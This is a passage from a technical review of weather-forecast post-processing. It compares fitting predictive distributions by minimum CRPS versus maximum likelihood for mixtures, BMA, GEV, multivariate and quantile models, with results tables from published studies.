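A closed form also gives exact slopes, which matter more as the number of parameters grows. The derivative of the CRPS with respect to the observation is 2F(y) − 1 for every continuous distribution. The slopes derived earlier for the normal CRPS are therefore a special case of two that hold for any family with a location and a scale:

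∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2F(y)

∂CRPS/∂σ = CRPS/σ − z[2F(y) − 1]

The first slope doesn't need a CRPS formula at all, while the second follows from the formula at no extra cost.

A neural network for post-processing takes ensemble statistics and other predictors as inputs and outputs the parameters of the predictive distribution. Training uses slopes to adjust the network's weights in small steps that lower the average score. The chain rule gives the slope for each weight by combining the two derivatives above with the rates at which the weight changes μ and σ. One backward pass computes all of these slopes. Without exact slopes, the computer would have to change each weight separately and recalculate the score to estimate its slope.

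Rasp and Lerch introduced this approach to ensemble post-processing in 2018, training neural networks to minimise the CRPS formula for the normal distribution. This was unusual for neural networks then, and they knew of only one earlier example, from astronomy. Their largest network had 24,116 adjustable parameters. They trained ten copies of it, each with ten passes through 1.6 million temperature forecasts from 2007 to 2015, which takes about 160 million evaluations of the CRPS and its gradient.

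On forecasts for 2016, the mean CRPS was 1.16 for the raw ensemble, 0.90 for EMOS fitted separately at each station, and 0.78 for the network. The gain came from the extra information that the network could use, such as cloud cover, radiation and the identity of the station. A minimal network with six parameters and the same inputs as EMOS scored 1.01, compared with 1.00 for EMOS with one set of coefficients for all stations. The next best score after the network's 0.78 was 0.80, from the EMOS benchmark that Rasp and Lerch fitted by maximum likelihood. The study shows that a large network can be trained successfully with the CRPS, but not that the CRPS works better than the likelihood.

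Later networks used the other formulas in the same way. *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks* (2020) used the truncated normal and described training with both the likelihood and the CRPS. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) gives a formula for a rainfall distribution that combines a probability of exactly zero with a truncated normal for wet cases. In *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025), networks trained on the CRPS predict all three GEV parameters, including the shape, for five groups of Swiss stations.

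An exact formula can still fail numerically during training. The truncated normal formula divides by p², where p is the probability above zero before truncation. If a network outputs μ = −10σ, p² is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which rounds to zero in the single precision common in network training. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) reports instabilities of this kind with a truncated logistic distribution. Keeping the location parameter nonnegative fixed them, because p is then at least one half. The restriction had no noticeable effect on the forecasts, because negative locations mostly occurred for weak gusts. The same study found that networks trained on the CRPS and on the likelihood performed equally well.

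## Distributions whose CRPS must be computed numerically

Most mixtures have no closed-form CRPS, even when each of their components has one. A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions. Forecasters use one when no single family suits both calm and stormy days, or when they want a separate distribution for each ensemble member. With two components, the density is

f(x) = ωg(x) + (1 − ω)h(x)

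where g and h are the component densities and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The log score is minus the logarithm of this sum, so it is easy to compute whenever the two densities are. The CRPS is harder because it squares the distribution function. In their 2017 study of combined forecasts, Baran and Lerch expand it as

CRPS(F, y) = ω² CRPS(G, y) + (1 − ω)² CRPS(H, y) + 2ω(1 − ω) C(y)

G and H are the distribution functions of the components. The cross term C(y) is the integral of GH below the observation y plus the integral of (1 − G)(1 − H) above it. The first two parts have closed forms for many families, but the cross term depends on the average distance between a draw from G and a draw from H, which usually has no closed form.

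Mixtures of normal distributions are the exception. Their CRPS has an exact formula because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The formula contains a double sum over the components, so it best suits mixtures with few of them. In *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Jobst (2024) keeps the number small by giving each group of interchangeable ensemble members one component, and fits the model with either the log score or the CRPS.

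For a truncated normal mixed with a log-normal, the difference between the two draws follows no standard distribution. The same is true of the mixture of a gamma and a truncated normal that Baran and Mihalina mention as a model for visibility.

### Bayesian model averaging and the EM algorithm

BMA produces the largest mixtures in post-processing, with one component for each ensemble member. The components are normal for temperature, and *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary* (Baran, Nemoda and Horányi, 2012) uses gamma components for wind speed. For rainfall, each component combines a point mass at zero with a gamma distribution for the cube root of any positive amount. A 52-member rainfall ensemble then has 1,326 pairs of different components, and none has a formula for the average distance between draws from its two components.

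Forecasters therefore usually fit BMA by maximum likelihood, using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm treats each past observation as if it came from one member's component, without knowing which one. It starts from a guess at the weights and the component parameters and repeats two steps:

1. For each past case, it calculates the probability that the observation came from each component. This is the component's weight times its density at the observation, divided by the sum of the same product over all components.
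2. It sets each weight to the average of that component's probabilities over the training cases. It then refits the component parameters by maximum likelihood, counting each case in proportion to its probability.

Suppose two members forecast 10 °C and 14 °C, both components have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the weights are equal. If the observed temperature is 11 °C, the component densities there are 0.176 and 0.065. The first step then assigns 73% of the observation to the first member and 27% to the second.

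No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. The algorithm works because maximizing the likelihood would split into a separate problem for each component if we knew which component produced each observation. Minimizing the CRPS would not split this way, because its cross terms tie every component to all the others.

Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, applied both estimation methods to ECMWF forecasts for northern tropical Africa. They fitted BMA by maximum likelihood and EMOS, with a GEV distribution censored at zero, by minimum CRPS. Both fits used the latest 20 days of data from all stations in a region. The table gives the mean CRPS in millimetres for one-day rainfall in the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014.

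| Forecast | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 4.50 | 2.63 | 6.99 |
| Climatology | 3.75 | 2.08 | 5.28 |
| EMOS, minimum CRPS | 3.75 | 2.15 | 5.25 |
| BMA, maximum likelihood | 3.71 | 2.07 | 5.20 |

BMA had the better CRPS in every region, although only EMOS was fitted by minimizing it. The two models differ in much more than their estimation method, so the result is weak evidence about the methods, but it does show that a good model fitted by likelihood can have a better CRPS than another model fitted by minimizing the CRPS. Neither model improved much on climatology, and Vogel and colleagues suspect this is because the global weather models represent tropical thunderstorms too crudely.

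### Three ways to compute the integral

The first way is quadrature, which evaluates a function at many points and adds up the results. In their 2015 wind study, Baran and Lerch split the CRPS integral at the observation:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ F(x)² dx, over x < y, + ∫ [1 − F(x)]² dx, over x > y

The integrand jumps at y, and standard quadrature rules lose accuracy at a jump. Splitting the integral at y leaves a smooth integrand on each side. Baran and Lerch found that this form was slightly faster than the alternatives and gave better verification scores.

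It was still very slow. Their training set for the ECMWF ensemble pooled 228 stations over 20 days, so each evaluation of the mean CRPS needed 4,560 integrals. The mixture has nine coefficients when the members are interchangeable. Under the assumptions used for the 2005 pressure fits (two evaluations per coefficient at each step, 50 steps and 100 points per integral), one day's fit needs about 4.1 million integrals, or 410 million values of the mixture's distribution function. Maximum likelihood needs 4.1 million values of the density. Daily refitting for a year by minimum CRPS needs about 150 billion values of the distribution function.

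The second way is to integrate over probabilities instead of outcomes, using the quantile function Q(τ):

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ (1{y ≤ Q(τ)} − τ)(Q(τ) − y) dτ

This form is convenient for a distribution with an explicit quantile function, such as the GEV. A mixture has no explicit quantile function, even if both components do, so the computer has to solve F(x) = τ iteratively at every integration point. This makes the quantile form slower than the split integral.

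The third way is sampling. The computer draws m values x₁ to xₘ from the forecast and replaces the two averages in E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′| with sample averages:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum has m² terms, but sorting the draws first reduces it to a single sum. Sampling works for any distribution that a computer can draw from. For mixtures, *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) derives a version that uses separate samples from each component. The weights then appear only as multipliers, so changing them during fitting requires no new draws.

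Estimating the CRPS from a small sample of draws makes the fitted distribution too narrow. The double sum includes the zero distance from each draw to itself, so the formula underestimates the mean distance between draws and penalizes spread too much. If the true distribution is normal and the forecaster fits σ with fresh random draws for every case, the expected score is best when σ is 17% too small with 10 draws, 3.9% with 50 and 0.2% with 1,000. The fair CRPS removes this error by dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m².

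Neural networks that correct ensemble members directly have a related problem. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) reports that the spread correction that minimises the ordinary CRPS depends on the number of members.

Forecasters can also replace random draws with evenly spaced quantiles. *COBASE* notes that these generally represent a distribution better. The fair correction is unnecessary with quantiles because it compensates for the randomness of the draws.

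### A wind mixture on three ensembles

Baran and Lerch modelled wind with a weighted mixture of a truncated normal, for ordinary days, and a log-normal, whose heavier tail suits strong winds. An earlier model switched between the two families when the ensemble median crossed a threshold, which had to be chosen for each ensemble. The mixture needs no threshold because its weight is estimated together with the other coefficients.

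Because minimum CRPS estimation was so slow, they also fitted the mixture by maximum likelihood. The comparison covers the same three ensembles as the truncated GEV study: the ECMWF ensemble at German stations, the Hungarian ensemble and the University of Washington ensemble. The intervals in the table have the nominal coverage of each ensemble's range, which is 96.1% for the ECMWF, 83.3% for Hungary and 77.8% for Washington. Scores and widths are in metres per second.

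| Ensemble | Method | Mean CRPS | Coverage | Average width | Uniformity rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF | Minimum CRPS | 1.030 | 94.3% | 7.71 | 68% |
| ECMWF | Maximum likelihood | 1.034 | 95.8% | 8.72 | 25% |
| Hungary | Minimum CRPS | 0.736 | 83.0% | 3.62 | 0% |
| Hungary | Maximum likelihood | 0.737 | 83.1% | 3.58 | 1% |
| Washington | Minimum CRPS | 1.105 | 79.0% | 4.77 | 47% |
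| Washington | Maximum likelihood | 1.108 | 78.1% | 4.78 | 31% |

The last column comes from a test of whether the PIT values are uniform. With tens of thousands of forecasts, the test rejects every model, even for trivial flaws. Baran and Lerch therefore applied it to 10,000 random subsamples of 2,500 forecasts each and counted the rejections, with fewer rejections indicating better calibration.

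The CRPS fit had the better mean CRPS on all three ensembles, by at most 0.4%. On the ECMWF data, the likelihood fit was clearly better calibrated, with intervals that were 13% wider and coverage much closer to the nominal 96.1%. In the 2005 temperature data, the wider likelihood intervals contained too many observations. But those were 66⅔% intervals, whereas a 96.1% interval reaches far into the tails, where minimum CRPS tends to give forecasts that are too narrow. On the Hungarian data, the two methods performed almost equally.

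The choice of distribution family mattered more than the estimation method. The test rejected the single truncated normal and the single log-normal, both fitted by minimum CRPS, in every subsample from all three ensembles. The mixtures had a slightly but statistically significantly better CRPS than those models on the ECMWF and Washington data. They also had a better log score than the threshold model for those two ensembles, but not a better CRPS overall.

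### Why the weights disagree

The two methods gave the truncated normal component very different weights on the ECMWF data, although their forecasts scored almost the same. The two series of daily weights had a correlation of only 0.063. The correlations for the other coefficients were between 0.92 and 0.97, except for the scale of the truncated normal, where the correlation was 0.28.

A rearrangement of the mixture formula explains how this can happen:

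CRPS(F, y) = ω CRPS(G, y) + (1 − ω) CRPS(H, y) − ω(1 − ω)D

where D = ∫ (G − H)² dx. A mixture therefore always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its components, and the size of the gain depends on how different the components are. Take a truncated normal with location 5 m/s and scale 2 m/s, and a log-normal with a mean of 5 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. For these two, D is only 0.016 m/s, so even equal weights gain just 0.004 m/s over the average of the two scores.

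If both components score equally well over the training data, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 worsens the mean CRPS by about 0.0014 m/s, or roughly 0.1%. Twenty days of training data are too few to detect this difference reliably. The two methods can therefore give very different weights but similar forecasts, so the weight should not be interpreted as the share of days that belong to each family.

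### Fitting a mixture in two steps

In the 2017 study, Baran and Lerch fitted the wind mixture by maximum likelihood only. They also tried to fit a rainfall mixture of a censored shifted gamma and a censored GEV by estimating all the coefficients together, but the optimiser had problems in early tests. They suspected that the score did not vary smoothly with the coefficients, and dropped the joint fit.

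Their replacement first fits each family separately by minimum CRPS, using that family's exact CRPS formula, then keeps those coefficients and estimates only how to combine the two distributions. The simplest combination is the linear pool, a weighted average with a single weight ω. Pooling tends to make forecasts too wide, because any difference between the centres of the components adds to the spread. One variant therefore rescales the components, and another passes the pooled distribution function through a beta distribution function with two more parameters. A fourth method averages many such beta transformations.

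The second step still needs numerical integration, but Baran and Lerch found a shortcut for the linear pool. If the components stay fixed over the training period, the mean CRPS is a quadratic function of ω, and its minimum is at

ω = ½ + (B − A)/(2D)

Here A and B are the mean CRPS of the first and second families, and D is now averaged over the training cases. If the formula gives a weight below 0 or above 1, the weight is set to the nearer of those two values. The integrals are computed only once, not again for each trial weight. The weight is unstable because it depends on the difference in mean CRPS divided by D. When D is 0.016 m/s, the first family gets all the weight once its mean CRPS is 0.016 m/s lower than the second's.

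The table compares results on the Washington and Hungarian ensembles. The mean CRPS is in metres per second for wind and millimetres for rain. The first family is the truncated normal for wind and the censored shifted gamma for rain. The second is the log-normal for wind and the censored GEV for rain.

| Forecast | Wind, Washington | Wind, Hungary | Rain, Washington | Rain, Hungary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
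| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.804 | 2.884 | 0.269 |
| First family | 1.114 | 0.735 | 2.198 | 0.258 |
| Second family | 1.113 | 0.740 | 2.227 | 0.264 |
| Joint mixture, maximum likelihood | 1.100 | 0.731 | – | – |
| Linear pool | 1.111 | 0.735 | 2.189 | 0.259 |
| Linear pool, shortcut | 1.111 | 0.735 | 2.189 | 0.262 |
| Rescaled pool | 1.111 | 0.737 | 2.190 | 0.263 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.110 | 0.738 | 2.184 | 0.261 |
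| Average of beta transformations | 1.106 | 0.738 | 2.288 | 0.267 |

For wind, the joint mixture had the best CRPS on both ensembles, even though Baran and Lerch fitted it by likelihood and most of the competing models by CRPS. Joint estimation lets each component specialise, whereas the two-step method combines two distributions, each fitted separately to all the days. For rain, pooling helped slightly on the Washington data but did not beat the better single family on the Hungarian data. The more flexible pools sometimes did worse than the plain one, which Baran and Lerch attribute to overfitting.

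The joint mixture's 1.100 on the Washington data is also better than the 1.108 they reported in 2015 for a likelihood fit to the same data. That gap is larger than the one between the two estimation methods in the earlier study, so details of the optimisation may matter as much as the choice of score.

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François et al., 2025) trains wind speed models on a weighted CRPS computed by sampling. In its mixture models, the component weights depend on the forecast wind speed, so that the heavier-tailed component can dominate in stronger winds. On Dutch winter data, the choice between single families and mixtures had no significant effect on performance.

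### Several weather variables at once

Heat stress depends on temperature and humidity together, and a wind vector has a west–east and a south–north component. For forecasts of several variables, the usual generalisation of the CRPS is the energy score:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

where X, X′ and y are now vectors and ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between points. Even the multivariate normal distribution has no analytical expression for this score, as *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) notes, so most studies estimate it by sampling. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) uses two estimators. One averages the distance over every pair of draws, and the other uses each draw in only one pair, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of draws instead of its square. For the normal distribution, numerical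 approximations are usually faster and more precise than sampling, according to *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019).

The density of a multivariate normal, by contrast, is a short formula, so forecasters usually fit these models by likelihood. Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012), in *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, fitted a bivariate normal distribution in three stages. They estimated the correlation between the two wind components once, from the previous year's data, as a wave-shaped function of the forecast wind direction. They then used recent data to estimate the means by least squares and the variances by maximum likelihood. They pointed out that the quantity they maximised is not a true likelihood, because forecast errors at nearby stations are not independent. It is still a mean log score, so the fit is valid as optimum score estimation.

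They tested the model on 19,282 forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in 2008. The version fitted separately at each station reduced the mean energy score from 2.47 m/s for the raw ensemble to 1.87 m/s. For wind speed alone, its mean CRPS was 1.07 m/s, against 1.08 m/s for a truncated normal model designed for that purpose.

A version that ignored the correlation scored 2.28 m/s, but this omission can hardly explain such a large gap. When two components have equal variances and a true correlation of 0.5, assuming independence worsens the expected energy score of a normal forecast by only 0.9%. The correlations in the team's regional model never exceeded 0.35 in absolute value.

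*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that this weak response to correlation is a known criticism of the energy score. The log score is more sensitive, penalising the missing correlation of 0.5 as heavily as a forecast of two uncorrelated components that is 34% too wide, an error that worsens the energy score by 2.5%. Likelihood is therefore attractive for multivariate models even apart from needing less computation, because it uses more of the information about how the variables depend on each other.

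In *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2020) compared a joint and a direct model for forecasting the heat index. The joint model is a bivariate normal for temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity), with 13 coefficients fitted by maximum likelihood. They drew samples from it and converted each pair of values into a heat index. The direct model is a GEV for the heat index itself, with five coefficients fitted by minimum CRPS.

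On ECMWF forecasts for 1,459 European stations in the summer of 2017, both models improved on the raw ensemble for about the first six forecast days. The joint model had a slightly better CRPS, but in the first week the CRPS of the competing models differed significantly at fewer than 6% of stations. The direct model was clearly better at forecasting the highest values of the index. For the single-variable models, maximum likelihood gave no significant improvement over minimum CRPS.

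Forecasters can avoid a joint fit by correcting each variable separately with an exact CRPS formula and then restoring the dependence between the variables. Ensemble copula coupling does this by drawing as many values from each corrected distribution as the ensemble has members, then reordering them to match the ranks of the raw members. If the third member was the warmest and most humid before correction, it still is afterwards. The method takes little computation, but it relies on the raw ensemble having realistic dependence. In the heat index study it performed worst of the three corrections, though the differences were small.

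The newest neural networks for wind vectors are still trained by maximum likelihood. In *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors*, Sato and Matsuda (2026) used ECMWF forecasts for 154 sites in northern Japan to train one network to predict a bivariate normal distribution and a second to reshape it where the normal fits badly. Recorded winds are rounded to certain speeds and directions, and a flexible density can raise its likelihood by concentrating on those values. Sato and Matsuda therefore replaced each observation with a random point within its rounding interval.

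In the 2025 test data, reshaping the normal distribution raised the typical density at the observed wind by 12%. It improved the energy score, computed from 1,000 draws per forecast, by only 0.8%. Training on the energy score would have pushed a model much less strongly toward this correction.

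## Distributions whose likelihood is irregular or unavailable

Sato and Matsuda spread out their rounded wind observations because a flexible density can gain likelihood by concentrating on a few recorded values. This is a mild case of a wider problem. A likelihood fit needs a density that is positive and finite at every training observation, and some weather models lack one. Rainfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero. An extreme value distribution can give an observation zero density, a mixture's density can become infinite, and some models have no computable density. The CRPS usually stays finite in these cases because it needs only the distribution function or a set of draws. How much this helps varies, and sometimes a small change to the likelihood is enough.

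### Rain that is exactly zero

Scheuerer gave two reasons for fitting his rainfall model, a GEV censored at zero, by minimum CRPS. First, even a high-resolution weather model often puts a shower in the wrong place, so its forecast for a single rain gauge can be far off, and he wanted a score that was robust to a few such cases. Second, he wanted a score that could handle a distribution that is discrete at zero and continuous above it.

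The need for a score that covers both parts does not rule out maximum likelihood. For a censored distribution, the log score is

−ln F(0) if the day is dry, and −ln f(y) if an amount y > 0 falls

where F and f are the distribution function and density before censoring. The expression mixes a probability with a density, which looks improper, but Waghmare and Ziegel define the log score for a density with respect to any suitable reference measure and note that it is strictly proper. Here the reference measure is ordinary length plus a unit mass at zero. Changing the units from millimetres to inches adds the same constant to the score of every wet case. The number of wet cases does not depend on the coefficients, so the fit does not move. For the censored GEV, with w = 1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ, the two parts are

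dry: (1 − ξμ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

wet: ln σ + (1 + 1/ξ) ln w + w^(−1/ξ)

These censored likelihoods are simpler than the CRPS formula, which needs incomplete gamma functions. Jordan and colleagues used likelihoods of this kind in their rainfall fits for Innsbruck.

The robustness argument is harder to dismiss, but it holds in only one direction. The table compares an ordinary outcome with a bad miss for two forecasts, with the shape parameter set to 0.2.

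| Forecast | Rain observed | Log score | CRPS (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location 0 mm, scale 1 mm | 0 mm | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Location 0 mm, scale 1 mm | 10 mm | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Location 4 mm, scale 1.5 mm | 5 mm | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Location 4 mm, scale 1.5 mm | 0 mm | 45.2 | 3.9 |

The log score penalizes an unexpected downpour only slightly, because the GEV has a heavy upper tail. The downpour's effect on the fit is also limited. When censoring is negligible and μ is fixed, even the most extreme downpour pulls the scale up only as strongly as 5 observations at μ pull it down under the log score, or 4.7 under the CRPS. By contrast, an outlier's effect on the fit of a normal distribution has no limit under the log score.

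But when a confident forecast of rain is followed by a dry day, the log score jumps to 45 because the GEV's lower tail is very thin. If μ is at least σ/ξ, which is 7.5 mm for this scale and shape, the forecast gives a dry day zero probability and the log score is infinite. Showers forecast in the wrong place produce misses of both kinds, so Scheuerer's concern was justified for the GEV family he used. A family with a separate probability of a dry day, such as the rainfall version of BMA, avoids the infinite score as long as that probability is never zero.

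Scheuerer's other remedy, which does not depend on the choice of score, was to stop the optimiser after one BFGS step a day. He reasoned that the first steps make the important adjustments, while later ones often fit random features of the training data. He allowed ten steps on the first day, when he had only guesses to start from. With full optimisation, the coefficient of the ensemble mean was fairly stable from day to day, but the coefficient of the fraction of dry members fluctuated because it has much less effect on the CRPS. Stopping early made it more stable. Scheuerer cites Hamill's earlier criticism that the EM algorithm overfits and so gives BMA members very unequal weights, which suggests that likelihood fits have the same problem and could benefit from the same remedy.

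### Limits that move with the parameters

A GEV distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ when its shape ξ is negative, and a lower limit there when ξ is positive. Suppose a forecast of the day's strongest gust has location 20 m/s, scale 4 m/s and shape −0.2, so its upper limit is 40 m/s. A gust of 39 m/s gets a log score of 13.4 and a CRPS of 15.0 m/s. A gust of 41 m/s gets an infinite log score and a CRPS of 17.0 m/s.

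During a likelihood fit, every training observation has to lie inside the distribution's limits, because the negative log-likelihood becomes infinite when a trial set of coefficients puts one outside. In a regression, each case has its own limit, because μ and σ depend on that day's ensemble. The practical remedy is to start the optimiser from a shape of zero, which has no limits, and to return a very large score for any trial that puts an observation outside. The CRPS stays finite for such trials, so a minimum CRPS fit can settle on coefficients under which one of its own training gusts was impossible.

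The moving limits also violate the standard assumption in maximum likelihood theory that the range of outcomes is fixed. In *Maximum likelihood estimators for the extreme value index*, Dombry (2013) attributes the two standard thresholds to a 1985 paper by Richard Smith. The estimates are consistent if the true shape is above −1, and they have the usual normal errors in large samples if it is above −½.

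The thresholds follow from how the density behaves near the upper limit. At a small distance d below the limit, the density is proportional to d^(κ−1), where κ = −1/ξ. The derivative of the log density with respect to the limit is proportional to 1/d, so the Fisher information contains the integral of d^(−2) × d^(κ−1). This integral is finite near d = 0 only if κ is above 2, which means the shape ξ is above −½.

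When the shape ξ is between −1 and −½, the upper limit of the distribution can be estimated more accurately than normal theory predicts, because the largest of n observations lies at a distance of order n^ξ from it. With 1,000 observations and ξ = −0.75, that distance is about 0.006 in units of the scale, compared with 0.03 for the usual rate of 1/√n. However, confidence intervals based on the curvature of the likelihood are no longer valid.

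When the shape is below −1, κ is less than 1 and the density rises to infinity at the limit. For any sample, fixing the shape at −2 and lowering the limit towards the largest observation makes the likelihood grow without bound. Dombry therefore defines the estimate as a local maximum. He shows that no local maximum has a shape of −1 or less, so no consistent estimate of this kind exists if the true shape is below −1.

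Smith's proof is incomplete. Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, point out that his class of distributions covers the GEV only for shapes between −½ and 0, and only after a change of parameters. He wrote that similar arguments would work for positive shapes but left out the details, and he did not mention a shape of zero. They also found a gap in the argument he did give, which needs averages to converge uniformly over a region of parameter values, while his assumptions guarantee convergence only at each value separately. Their proof closes this gap for all shapes above −½.

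Their result still concerned the best point within a bounded region that contains the true parameters. Zhang and Shaby (2020), in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator*, proved that with enough data this local maximum is also the only global maximum among shapes between −½ and n − 1. The upper limit is needed because the likelihood becomes infinite again once the shape exceeds n − 1, for any sample whose values are not all equal. With 40 cases that means a shape above 39, which is outside any sensible search range.

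Weather forecasters can mostly ignore these results if their program restricts the shape. Scheuerer's range of −0.278 to 1 lies entirely inside the regular region. The CRPS can handle lower shapes than the likelihood can, because the precision of its estimates depends on the integral of (∂F/∂θ)², which is finite for shapes down to −2. But the closed-form CRPS requires a shape below 1, so the likelihood can handle higher shapes.

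### Mixtures that collapse onto one observation

A mixture can have an infinite likelihood even when each of its components is well behaved. For example, a model for 100 observations from a standard normal distribution, one of them exactly zero, might give 99% of its weight to the standard normal and 1% to a second normal centred on zero. Adding the second component lowers the total log-likelihood of the other 99 observations by about 1.0, because each loses 1% of its density. The gain at zero grows without limit as the second component's standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

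| Standard deviation of the small component | Change in total log-likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | +1.4 |
| 0.000001 | +8.2 |
| 0.000000001 | +15.1 |

The gain is unbounded, so the likelihood has no maximum. *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures* (2007) credits this observation to Day in 1969 and extends it to mixtures of other location-scale families. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models* (2024) notes that the likelihood is also unbounded for mixtures of gamma distributions, which matters for forecasting wind and rain.

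The CRPS cannot collapse in this way because it is never negative. However narrow the 1% component becomes, it lowers the CRPS of the central case from 0.234 to no less than 0.229.

A shared standard deviation σ also removes the problem, because shrinking one component shrinks them all. Any observation that is not exactly at a component's centre then lowers the log-likelihood in proportion to 1/σ², which outweighs the log(1/σ) gain from the other observations as σ shrinks. A BMA model for temperature with one standard deviation for all members is therefore safe as long as at least one training observation is not matched exactly by any member's corrected forecast. With separate standard deviations, a component with mean a + bX can pass exactly through two training cases, and the likelihood then grows without bound as that component's σ shrinks to zero.

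Where the components need different spreads, statisticians have several repairs:

- Hathaway proposed a constrained version of maximum likelihood in 1985, which keeps the likelihood bounded.
- Ridolfi and Idier put an inverse gamma prior on the variances in 2001. Its logarithm contains a term proportional to −1/σ², which beats the gain from shrinking.
- A penalty on the likelihood works in the same way. *Strong consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator for finite mixtures* proves that a penalty on the ratios of the components' scales gives a consistent estimate, but warns that a badly chosen penalty leaves the likelihood unbounded.

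The simplest approach is to ignore the infinite peaks and use the largest finite local maximum. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) explains that this estimator is consistent, while the degenerate maximum is not. Baran and Lerch's mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal for wind speed can degenerate in the same way, since one component could shrink onto a single observation while the other covers the rest. Their likelihood fits still gave good forecasts on all three ensembles. Presumably the optimiser started from reasonable values and stopped at a reasonable local maximum, with thousands of training cases making the narrow peaks hard to find.

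### Models with a distribution function but no usable density

Max-stable models describe the highest values at several places together, such as the year's heaviest rainfall at each of 30 gauges. After a transformation that gives every site the same kind of distribution, the probability that no site i exceeds its level xᵢ is

exp{−V(x₁, …, x_d)}

where V describes how strongly the sites depend on one another. A likelihood needs the density, which comes from differentiating this expression once for every site. Each differentiation multiplies the number of terms, because the result has one term for every way of dividing the sites into groups. Five sites give 52 terms, ten give 115,975, and 30 give about 8 × 10²³.

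Yuen and Stoev (2013), in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, avoided the density by fitting the distribution function directly. This is the preprint of the work that Gebetsberger and colleagues credit with the theory for minimum CRPS estimates. The method draws random weights u₁ to u_d, divides each site's value by its weight and keeps the largest result. This maximum has the distribution function exp{−V(u)/r}, so its CRPS has a closed form. The total score sums the CRPS over 1,000 random sets of weights. Yuen and Stoev multiplied the integrand of the CRPS by 1/√r because the distribution has an infinite mean, which would otherwise make the average score infinite.

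The method was tested on 500 simulated data sets, using a five-site model simple enough for maximum likelihood. The table gives the standard deviations of the estimates for a scale parameter (true value 5) and a dependence parameter (true value 0.7).

| Sample size | Scale, CRPS | Scale, likelihood | Dependence, CRPS | Dependence, likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.319 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
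| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Yuen and Stoev describe their estimator as about half as efficient as maximum likelihood, which fits the ratio of the standard deviations. Efficiency is usually defined as a ratio of variances, and by that definition it is only about 0.3 to 0.4, far below the 0.81 to 0.95 for a single normal sample.

The main alternative to the CRPS method is composite likelihood, which multiplies the densities of all pairs of sites and ignores higher-order dependence. In a simulation with 30 sites, 100 observations and a true dependence range of 100, the composite likelihood estimate of the range had a standard deviation of 15. The CRPS estimate had a standard deviation of 114, which makes it nearly useless. The CRPS method has an advantage only when pairs do not contain enough information. Yuen and Stoev constructed two three-site models with the same pairwise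 distributions, so composite likelihood cannot distinguish them. The CRPS method selected the wrong model in 33% of trials with 100 observations and in 7% with 1,000.

### Models made of quantiles

Other forecasts consist of quantiles, the values that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. Quantile regression estimates each one by minimising the pinball loss, which for a forecast q at level τ is τ(y − q) if the observation y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. At the 90% level, a forecast that is 3 m/s too low has a loss of 2.7, and one that is 3 m/s too high has a loss of 0.3. The total loss is therefore smallest when 90% of observations lie below the forecast.

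The CRPS is twice the average of the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, so fitting many evenly spaced quantiles by pinball loss is very nearly minimum CRPS estimation without a distribution family. The likelihood has no direct counterpart, because the density at a quantile is the reciprocal of the slope of the quantile function. The density therefore depends on how the forecaster joins the fitted quantiles, and beyond the outermost ones it depends entirely on an assumed tail.

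Kocsis and Baran used this method as an alternative to EMOS in their comparison of the ECMWF's two ensembles. They fitted 50 quantiles, at levels from 1/51 to 50/51, as smooth functions of the raw ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the fit is calibrated, about 4% of observations fall outside the outermost quantiles, where the fit defines no density for a log score to use. Separate fits can put the 60% quantile below the 50% one, so they added constraints to keep the quantiles in order. They also fitted the logarithm of wind speed plus 0.01 m/s to keep the forecasts from going negative, so the loss they minimised corresponds to a CRPS on the logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to errors in light winds.

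EMOS with a truncated normal distribution, fitted by minimizing the CRPS, was better on most measures, especially at short lead times. Dropping the assumption of a distribution family gave no overall advantage here, although Kocsis and Baran note that methods without this assumption often do better elsewhere, for example in forecasts of solar power.

### Training on samples with the fair CRPS

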